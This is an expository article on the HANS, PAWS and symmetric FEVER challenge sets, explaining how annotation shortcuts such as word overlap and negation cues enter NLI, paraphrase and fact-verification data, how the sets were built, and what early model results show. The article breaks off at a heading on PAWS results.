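# HANS, PAWS and Symmetric FEVER as Tests of Debiased Language Models

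## Sentence-pair tasks, shortcuts and tests outside the training distribution

HANS, PAWS and symmetric FEVER are test sets for language models, all from 2019. Each consists of pairs of short texts. The model must decide whether one text follows from the other (HANS), whether the two mean the same (PAWS), or whether one is evidence for the other (symmetric FEVER). Language models of that period already did well on the usual benchmarks for these tasks. The three sets contain pairs that a model gets wrong if it answers from surface features, such as how many words the two texts share. Researchers now use them mainly to evaluate debiasing methods, which are changes to training meant to make a model rely less on such features.

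### The three tasks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. The label for the last case is "neutral". The usual training set is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, for which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 392,702 training pairs across fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone calls and travel guides. One premise in the corpus reads "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and its hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The label is neutral, since the premise gives no reason for the diet. (One of the four people who checked this pair called it entailment. The boundaries between the labels are softer than an accuracy figure suggests.)

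Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. The standard training set here is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of real questions from the website Quora. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine language tasks, lists 364,000 training pairs for QQP and gives the share of non-paraphrases as 63%. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, "Why was Christopher Columbus considered a villain?" is labeled a duplicate of a wordier question about the reasons for considering him a villain.

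In fact verification, the model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and altering them. The sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, and under the guidelines annotators were to choose "not enough info" there. The full FEVER task also requires a system to find the evidence in Wikipedia. Researchers studying shortcuts mostly skip that step and give the model the evidence with the claim, which makes fact verification a sentence-pair task much like NLI.

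### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Most of the models that researchers have run on these tests were trained in two stages. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pretrained on unlabelled text containing 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on either side. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source.

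The second round of training, fine-tuning, uses labelled examples of a single task. For a sentence pair, the network receives both texts as one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between them. It computes a vector *C* at the front marker, and one new layer with weights *W* turns *C* into a probability for each label, softmax(*CW*ᵀ). Training adjusts *W* and all the pretrained parameters (110 million in the smaller BERT, 340 million in the larger) to make the right label more probable. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning takes an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors. Their larger model reached 86.7% on MNLI.

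This procedure doesn't specify how the model should arrive at the label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that if a crude feature of the input gives the right label most of the time, the training objective does little to make the model learn anything better.

### How shortcuts get into the data

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. NLI datasets contain many shortcuts because of how people wrote them. For MNLI, crowdworkers read a line of text and wrote three new sentences: one definitely correct given the line, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. Only 387 workers produced some 433,000 pairs, an average of more than a thousand each. People who write that many false sentences will develop habits, such as adding "not", which is the easiest way to make a sentence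 false.

In 2018 two groups measured how much these habits reveal about the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common label. On MNLI that baseline is 35.4%, and the classifier scored 53.9%. On SNLI, MNLI's predecessor from Stanford, whose premises are photo captions, it scored 67.0% against a baseline of 34.3%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a neural network on ten NLI datasets. Their model beat the baseline on six of them, with the largest relative gains on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose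 hypotheses people had written from scratch.

Gururangan and colleagues found that the words "nobody", "no" and "never" were cues for contradiction. Entailed hypotheses often used generic words like "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones often added a purpose. They traced some of this to the SNLI instructions, whose sample premise about two dogs in a field came with an entailed sentence about animals outdoors and a neutral one about puppies running to catch a stick. Workers also often made an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise, so 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses contain only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a model that predicts entailment whenever an SNLI hypothesis contains only the premise's words will be right about 96 times in 100.

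FEVER has the same problem on the claim side. Thorne and colleagues noticed during trials that most annotators struggled to negate a claim in any way other than adding "not", and they redesigned the interface to discourage it. That was not enough. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, measured how often a phrase *w* goes with a label *l*,

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

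and found that "did not" goes with "refutes" 83% of the time in the training claims, although only about a fifth of those claims carry that label. A BERT model that saw only the claims reached 61.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%. Part of this could in principle be honest knowledge of the world, since BERT had read Wikipedia. To check, they trained a different claim-only network from random word vectors, which carry no such knowledge, and it still reached 54.1%. A stronger pretrained model does not change the picture much either: *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) gives 61.5% for a claim-only RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with far more pretraining text, and 88.9% for the same model with evidence.

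QQP contains a shortcut even though Quora's users, not crowdworkers, wrote its questions for their own purposes. Two questions in QQP that use exactly the same words usually mean the same thing. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) counted about 1,000 such pairs, only 20% of which were not paraphrases. QQP therefore has very few pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", from which a model could learn that word order matters.

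*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same problem in NLI hypotheses written by language models instead of crowdworkers, where hypothesis-only classifiers also beat the baseline. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns distinct from crowdworkers'.

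A hypothesis-only score shows that the label leaks into the hypothesis, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses the leak. To begin testing this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into "easy" pairs, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. One of the best NLI models of the day scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. This gap is consistent with the model relying on the cues, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, and the split cannot be used to separate these explanations.

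### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

Researchers usually test a model on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. Accuracy on these held-out examples, which were collected in the same way as the training data, is called in-distribution accuracy. It can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because the held-out examples come from the same people with the same habits. In FEVER's development set, for example, "did not" goes with "refutes" 90% of the time, so the cue works even better there than in training.

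An out-of-distribution test takes its examples from a different distribution than the training data, but shortcuts learned in training may still work on it. Half of MNLI's test pairs are from genres absent from the training data, such as face-to-face conversations and fundraising letters. The larger version of BERT scores 85.9% on these pairs and 86.7% on those from familiar genres. The premise-blind classifier of Gururangan and colleagues also does almost as well on the new genres, losing less than two points to score 52.3%. Its shortcut still works because the crowdworkers' habits stayed the same when the genre of the premises changed.

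A challenge set is an out-of-distribution test built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers or no information. A small invented example shows why this makes a difference. Take 1,000 ordinary NLI pairs, with only two labels for simplicity, "entailed" and "not entailed". In 100 of the pairs every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and 90 of those 100 are entailed. Two models each get 810 of the other 900 pairs right. On the 100 overlapping pairs the competent model works out the meaning and is right nine times in ten, whatever the label. The other model takes the shortcut and answers "entailed" every time, which also makes it right on 90. Both end up with 900 out of 1,000. Now give them a challenge set that contains only overlapping pairs, half of them entailed:

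| | Ordinary test set | Challenge set | Entailed half | Non-entailed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent model | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Shortcut user | 90% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Real networks do learn the kind of rule in the second row. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules can separate them: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three also work on test pictures with the same layout. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy dropped to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

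### What a challenge set can do to a shortcut

Builders of challenge sets have a choice about how to treat the shortcut, and the choice affects what a score means.

A test set can reverse a shortcut, so that a model that follows it gets the wrong answer. The "hard" pairs do this for hypothesis cues, since they are defined as the pairs that a classifier without access to the premise gets wrong. A model that relies only on the shortcut scores far below chance on such a set, which makes it easy to identify. However, a model could also score well by using the shortcut in reverse. Gururangan and colleagues saw a similar risk when they considered filtering the training data. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, where it would become a new cue.

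Test designers can also make the shortcut uninformative by keeping the feature but having it occur equally often with each label. In Symmetric FEVER, every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so p(*l* | *w*) is exactly 0.5 for any phrase *w* in a claim. No rule based on the claim alone, including the reverse of the shortcut, can exceed 50% accuracy.

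A test set can also hold the shortcut feature constant. Every hypothesis in HANS is made of words from its premise, and all PAWS pairs have high word overlap, whatever their labels. Overlap therefore doesn't distinguish the labels, and a model that relies on it gives every pair the same label. Its accuracy is the share of pairs that have that label. In HANS, where half the pairs are entailed, a model that always predicts entailment scores 50%, and all its errors are on non-entailed pairs.

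How researchers interpret results on a test set like HANS matters as much as how the set was built. In the non-entailed half of HANS, the shortcut always gives the wrong answer, so a model that answered "not entailed" to everything would score 100% there. On the whole set it would score 50%, the same as a model that always followed the shortcut.

### What a higher score leaves open

A challenge set measures a model's answers but not how the model reached them. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal representation whether a sentence pair had full word overlap. The probe was right 88.8% of the time on models with ordinary fine-tuning. One of the strongest debiasing methods they tried raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs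 of HANS from 38.9% to 74.0%, and it also raised the probe's accuracy to 93.0%. The debiased models answered as if they relied less on overlap, even though information about it was easier to extract from their representations. These findings are compatible, since a model may need to detect overlap in order to discount it, and a probe shows that information is present without showing that the answers depend on it. But they rule out the simplest explanation, that debiasing raises the score by removing the shortcut from the model.

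Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology: researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning explains its behaviour well enough. The rule applies to improvements as well as to first results. A debiased model that scores higher on HANS, PAWS or symmetric FEVER may have become better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair, or it may only predict the negative label more often. It may rely less on the one shortcut that the test targets but as much as before on others. The gain may also be due to chance variation between training runs, since symmetric FEVER has only 956 pairs and the Quora part of PAWS has only 677 for evaluation.

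## How HANS is built and what its first results showed

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models trained on MNLI had learned any of three shortcuts, all of which lead to the answer "entailment".

### Three nested shortcuts

The lexical overlap shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, in any order. The subsequence shortcut applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The constituent shortcut applies only when that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" are an unbroken stretch but not a grammatical unit, because the subject of "danced" is the senator.

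| Shortcut | Entailed pair | Non-entailed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

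Every constituent of a sentence is also a subsequence of it, and every subsequence has full word overlap with the sentence. A model that follows the overlap shortcut will therefore label all six pairs "entailment". A model that follows only the constituent shortcut will get the last non-entailed pair wrong, but it could get the other two non-entailed pairs right.

### Why MNLI does little to discourage them

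McCoy and colleagues counted how many MNLI training pairs support each shortcut and how many contradict it. The shortcuts are nested, so the counts in the first row include those in the second, which include those in the third.

| Shortcut | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Shortcut right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

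*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) reports a closely matching independent count of 2,139 full-overlap pairs labeled entailment, 172 labeled contradiction and 69 labeled neutral.

The 261 pairs that contradict the first shortcut may not be enough to stop a model from learning it. Even a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by adding a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation, and keeping the first for everything else. The other 128 pairs, about one training pair in 3,000, require something better. For example, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is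 a subcategory of consistency".

The imbalance probably arose because crowdworkers tended to build entailed sentences from the premise's words. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest they did this to save effort. There are easier ways to write a false sentence than rearranging the premise until it means something else, and McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, thought it very unlikely that untrained annotators would do that. This explanation is conjecture because nobody watched the workers, but the counts are what we would expect if it were true.

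### Templates and controls

HANS grew out of that 2018 pilot, in which McCoy and Linzen tried a single construction. One pair had the premise "The Knights believed the story was awful" and the hypothesis "The Knights believed the story". They generated 200 such pairs from material in MNLI and kept the 88 that at least two of three crowdworkers judged sensible and not entailed.

For HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. Each shortcut has five templates that produce entailed pairs and five that produce non-entailed ones. One of the non-entailed subsequence templates reads

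The N₁ P the N₂ V. ↛ The N₂ V.

where N is a noun, P a preposition, V a verb, and the struck-through arrow means "does not entail". It yields pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program filled each template 1,000 times, which makes 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. (Most of the templates come in several versions, so McCoy and colleagues also call them subcases.)

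McCoy and colleagues controlled for three things, the first of which was plausibility. Swapping the nouns in "The student read the book" gives "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without looking at the premise. They therefore chose a vocabulary in which every noun makes sense as the subject of every verb or as the object of every transitive one. As a result, many HANS sentences describe people such as judges, doctors and actors advising, thanking or avoiding one another.

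To recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a model must have learned that a clause can follow "believed". Testing this would be unfair to a model whose training data contained the verb only with a simple object, so HANS uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction a template needs.

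They also kept the three groups of examples separate. No hypothesis in the overlap group is a subsequence of its premise, and none in the subsequence group is a constituent. So although the shortcuts are nested, a score on one group reflects only that kind of pair.

### From three labels to two

MNLI has three labels, while HANS has two, "entailment" and "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction because the choice between them was unclear for many of their pairs. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" does not rule out that the actor also helped the judge, which suggests "neutral". But readers will usually assume that the help went one way, so MNLI's annotators might well have labeled "The actor helped the judge" a contradiction.

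A model trained on MNLI produces probabilities for three labels: "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest probability and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Adding the probabilities of those two labels first can change the result. If a model gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction, their method yields "entailment", while adding first yields "non-entailment". The choice hardly mattered because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability. Merging the two labels before training also gave similar results.

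A model that picks among the three labels at random gets 67% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right and 33% of the entailed ones, because two of the three labels count as "non-entailment". Its overall score is 50%, the same as that of a model that always answers "entailment", whose errors are all on non-entailed pairs. Researchers usually quote chance as 50% for each half of the dataset, which is the score for picking at random between two labels.

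### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and chose them because they represent sentences differently. The Decomposable Attention model matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis, without information about their order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence. SPINN receives a parse tree and combines phrases according to it. The fourth model, the smaller version of BERT, was the only one pretrained on a large body of text. The table gives accuracy in percent, with results on the non-entailed half of HANS split by shortcut.

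| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

The models answered "entailment" to nearly everything, which is the answer the shortcuts produce. They were not guessing, although the last column alone would suggest it.

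BERT's few successes fall on a handful of templates. Its accuracy on all fifteen non-entailed ones was as follows.

| Group | Premise and hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
| | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
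| | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
| | The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
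| | The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. → The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 50% |
| | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
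| | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
| | Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

The 39% on conjunctions (sentences with "and") is less impressive because BERT also answered "non-entailment" to 23% of the entailed conjunctions in the overlap group, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with "The secretaries saw the actors". Its 77% accuracy on these was its worst result on any entailed template. With prepositional phrases ("behind the manager"), BERT answered "non-entailment" to 25% of the pairs where that was correct and 0% of those where it was wrong, which is better evidence that it could tell some of the pairs apart.

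BERT also did worse on subsequences than on constituents, although the constituent shortcut is a special case of the subsequence shortcut. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT may have learned the subsequence shortcut along with some exceptions, such as for clauses that begin with "unless".

The failures on HANS could come from the models or from the training data. SPINN, which has access to parse trees, did better on subsequences and constituents than the two other models without pretraining, although all three had the same training. MNLI must therefore contain some signal against the shortcuts that a model with parse trees can use. For BERT, McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the data. Earlier work had shown that the same pretrained BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object, but it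 got 0% on sentences with the two swapped. Min and colleagues call this explanation the Missed Connection Hypothesis. It holds that BERT has the syntactic knowledge, but MNLI has too few examples showing how syntax affects inference. Under the rival Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, the pretrained model lacks that knowledge. Min and colleagues added a few hundred sentences with subject and object swapped to the training data, and their results favour a missed connection for most constructions but missing knowledge for passives.

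Later runs gave a similar result for BERT and a better one for its successor, RoBERTa. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and the smaller version of RoBERTa in the ordinary way, three times each. BERT averaged 52.4% on HANS as a whole, and RoBERTa averaged 74.5%. On non-entailed pairs, RoBERTa averaged 81% for overlap but only 30% for subsequences and 41% for constituents. Single runs are unreliable, since *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across runs of the same BERT model.

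Newer models also have this problem. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on a small part of MNLI got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed pairs right.

### How people did

HANS would be of little use as a test of models if people failed it in the same way, so McCoy and colleagues gave HANS pairs to crowdworkers and to three linguists who did not know the project. The linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study of the same population. The 76% covers only 95 of the 200 crowdworkers, because McCoy and colleagues discarded the other 105 for missing at least one of ten easy control questions.

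Some of the templates are hard for anyone who reads quickly. In an older psycholinguistic experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" made the subsequence error and said that Jerry had played the violin. But this error doesn't dominate human performance on HANS as it does the models'. The crowdworkers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs right, while BERT got 97% and 12%.

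### What a HANS score supports

McCoy and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as consistent with the three shortcuts. They are right to word this carefully, because a model can fail on the non-entailed half for other reasons.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, set out one of them. They separate two properties of a feature, which they borrow from the theory of causation. Let *Y*(*X* = *x*) be the label an example would have if someone set feature *X* to the value *x*. Averaged over contexts, the probability of necessity is

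PN = p( *Y*(*X* ≠ *x*) ≠ *y* | *X* = *x*, *Y* = *y* ),

the chance that an example with the feature and the label *y* would lose the label if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is

PS = p( *Y*(*X* = *x*) = *y* | *X* ≠ *x*, *Y* ≠ *y* ),

the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. Word overlap has a high PN for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and if one changes "actor" in the hypothesis to "teacher", the entailment is gone. Even a perfect reader has to pay attention to whether the words match. The mistake is to treat the match as sufficient, and HANS tests for that by holding overlap fixed while the label changes.

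When overlap stays fixed, something else must change the label. In HANS this is often a construction that is rare in MNLI, such as a passive or an adverb like "probably". A model that doesn't understand the construction will fail whether or not it relies on overlap. To show this effect, Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. On non-entailed pairs, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs, while the larger RoBERTa scored 56.2% and 93.6%.

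But the MNLI figures probably overstate the models' ability. Because the overlap threshold is 80%, a hypothesis can contain a word that gives the answer away, such as "not", and among full-overlap pairs in the training set, about half of the non-entailed ones can be solved by looking for a negation. The comparison shows that BERT does not answer "entailment" to every high-overlap pair, but it does not show how much of the failure on HANS is due to the shortcut and how much to unfamiliar syntax.

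Ravuru and Srivastava tested dependence on overlap more directly by changing the overlap itself, which HANS never does. They had one language model rewrite MNLI pairs to remove a surface pattern while keeping the correct label, and had another model check the label. A model that understood the pairs perfectly would give the same answers before and after. Removing overlap patterns lowered the probability BERT and RoBERTa assigned to "entailment", and the drop passed both a significance test and a minimum effect size. The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any single one. Even so, it is better evidence that these models depend on overlap than a low HANS score alone.

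Right answers are no easier to interpret. In the 2018 pilot, the five models got between 3% and 24% of the pairs right, but most of those pairs had a negation in the premise. When McCoy and Linzen removed the negations, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%, so the models had been using the negations as a different shortcut.

On the entailed half, the shortcut and real understanding both produce the correct answer. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) estimated which training examples contributed most to one such answer from BERT, for the pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training examples that most supported the answer included one whose two sentences were identical ("Because you're having fun") and another that paired "Inverse price caps"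 with "Inward caps on price". None of the top four involved passives. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that a correct answer may rest on the shortcut.

A high score on non-entailed pairs can be a sign of a worse model. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuned models that avoid the constituent shortcut tend to do poorly on MNLI and on most other diagnostic sets. It suggests the reason is that these models have not learned syntax and so cannot recognise a constituent.

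The size of HANS can also mislead, because its 30,000 pairs cover only 30 constructions, in short sentences with a small vocabulary. All 1,000 pairs for a construction have the same label, so a model that learned one narrow rule, such as answering "non-entailment" after an opening "unless", would gain up to 1,000 correct answers, or 3.3 points of overall accuracy. Every pair also has complete word overlap, so a model could score 100% and still wrongly reject entailed hypotheses that share few words with their premises.

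## How PAWS and symmetric FEVER are built

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tests for the same shortcut as HANS, but its sentences come from real text instead of templates. Zhang and colleagues started from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences and made pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in word order. Only some of these pairs are paraphrases. Symmetric FEVER tests for a different shortcut, relying on phrases in a claim that give away its label.

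### Word swapping

The first method of making PAWS pairs rearranges the words of an existing sentence. One program tags each word with its part of speech, and another tags names of people, places and organizations. The sequence of tags becomes a template with one slot per word or name, and the sentence's words and names are candidates for any slot with the same tag. In "Flights from New York to Florida", for example, "New York" and "Florida" are both tagged as locations, so both are candidates for each of the two location slots.

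A beam search then fills the slots from left to right. At each slot, it extends the partial sentences with the available candidates, scores the results with a language model trained on a billion words, and keeps the best 100. It can use each candidate only once, so if "Florida" goes into the first location slot, "New York" has to go into the second. The resulting sentence, "Flights from Florida to New York", has exactly the same words as the original but a different meaning.

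Many sentences have no sensible rearrangement. Zhang and colleagues took the best sentence *s*′ that the search found, other than the original *s*, and kept the pair only if

LM(*s*′) ≥ LM(*s*) − 3.0,

where LM is the log-likelihood under the language model. With natural logarithms, the new sentence could be at most e³ ≈ 20 times less probable than the original. They also removed 99% of the pairs in which the search had merely reordered a list, turning "A and B" into "B and A". Only about 3% of the candidates survived, which left 16,280 pairs from Quora and 50,000 from Wikipedia. One of them asks "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

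### Human judgment

Annotators read each new sentence without seeing its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They rejected 12% of the Quora sentences and 5% of the Wikipedia ones. Most corrections were minor, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple".

Five people then judged whether the two sentences in each remaining pair were paraphrases, taking about 24 seconds per judgment. Their answers matched the majority 92.0% of the time for Quora and 94.7% for Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four of the five agreed. For example, they dropped a pair in which one question asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the other asked why 21st-century music is so different from 20th-century music, because only three of the five thought the questions differed. The remaining pairs therefore have clearer labels than a random sample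 of such pairs would.

The judges called 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs non-paraphrases. English relies heavily on word order, so moving words around usually changes the meaning. A model that always answered "no" would have scored about 88% on a test set made only of swapped Wikipedia pairs.

### Back translation and label balancing

To get more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues translated Wikipedia sentences into German with one system and back into English with another. They produced five German versions of each sentence and five English versions of each German one. They chose German because it led to more reordering than the other languages they tried. In one example, back-translation moved "In 1953" to the front of "The team also toured in Australia in 1953."

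They filtered the results for word overlap by counting how often each word occurs in the two sentences and taking the cosine of the two count vectors **u** and **v**:

α = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|).

Swapped pairs have α = 1. Back translations needed an α of at least 0.9 to pass, which is a strict limit. If two sentences each have *n* distinct words and differ in only one, α is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so they need at least ten words to pass. "Erikson formed the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians" has exactly ten, and its back translation replaces "formed" with "founded", so α is 0.9. "Flights to Florida from NYC" is a good paraphrase of the New York sentence, but its α is only 0.73.

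Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the word order changed. If a line connects each word in the first sentence to the same word in the second, the inversion rate is the share of pairs of lines that cross. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have six words each, which gives 15 pairs of lines. Five of them cross, so the rate is 0.33. For back translations, they only made sure that at least half had a rate above 0.02. A 20-word sentence exceeds that rate if one word moves past four others. Many of the paraphrases in the Wikipedia part are therefore reordered much less than the New York example.

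Five people judged each of the 26,897 back-translated pairs, and 94.9% turned out to be paraphrases. Simply adding these pairs to the swapped ones would have created a new shortcut, because traces of machine translation would have predicted "yes". The balancing step makes this less of a problem by combining the output of both methods. Suppose that swapping turned *s*₁ into *s*₂ and that back translation turned *s*₁ into *s*₁′. Zhang and colleagues then also paired *s*₂ with *s*₁′ and worked out the label from the two earlier judgments:

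| *s*₁ and *s*₂ | *s*₁ and *s*₁′ | New pair, *s*₂ and *s*₁′ |
|---|---|---|
| paraphrase | paraphrase | paraphrase |
| not a paraphrase | paraphrase | not a paraphrase |
| paraphrase | not a paraphrase | not a paraphrase |
| not a paraphrase | not a paraphrase | unknown, left out |

For instance, let *s*₁ be "Flights from New York to Florida", *s*₂ be "Flights from Florida to New York", and *s*₁′ be "Flights to Florida from New York". The new pair, *s*₂ and *s*₁′, is a non-paraphrase, although *s*₁′ is a back translation of *s*₁.

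The Quora part contains only swapped pairs, in the proportions in which the judges labeled them, because the translation systems did poorly on Quora questions and the labels there were already more balanced.

### The Quora part and the Wikipedia part

| Part of PAWS | Training | Development | Test | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 11,988 | 677 | none | 31.3% |
| Wikipedia | 49,401 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 44.2% |
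| Wikipedia, swapped pairs only | 30,397 | none | none | 9.6% |

The third row contains swapped pairs without a back-translated counterpart, which Zhang and colleagues released as additional training data. They also released 656,000 pairs that nobody had judged, labeling every swapped pair a non-paraphrase and every back-translated pair a paraphrase. Based on human judgments of the other Wikipedia pairs, about 12% of the non-paraphrase labels and 5% of the paraphrase labels would be wrong.

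Researchers who test debiasing methods usually train on QQP and evaluate on the 677 Quora pairs, as *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) and *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) did. These pairs come from QQP's development and test questions, and there were too few to set some aside for a separate test set. Researchers who use them to choose between versions of a method therefore have no fresh Quora pairs left for the final result. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PAWS*, QQP's license prevents distribution of the Quora part, so researchers have to rebuild it from QQP with a script.

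The 31.3% in the table is the share of paraphrases among all 12,665 Quora pairs. The share among the 677 is probably slightly lower, because a bag-of-words model, which should call almost any such pair a paraphrase, gets 29.0% of them right. A model that always answers "paraphrase" therefore scores about 30%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores about 70%. A single accuracy figure for this part means little without that 70% for comparison, so Utama and colleagues report accuracy on each label separately.

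### The 2019 results on PAWS

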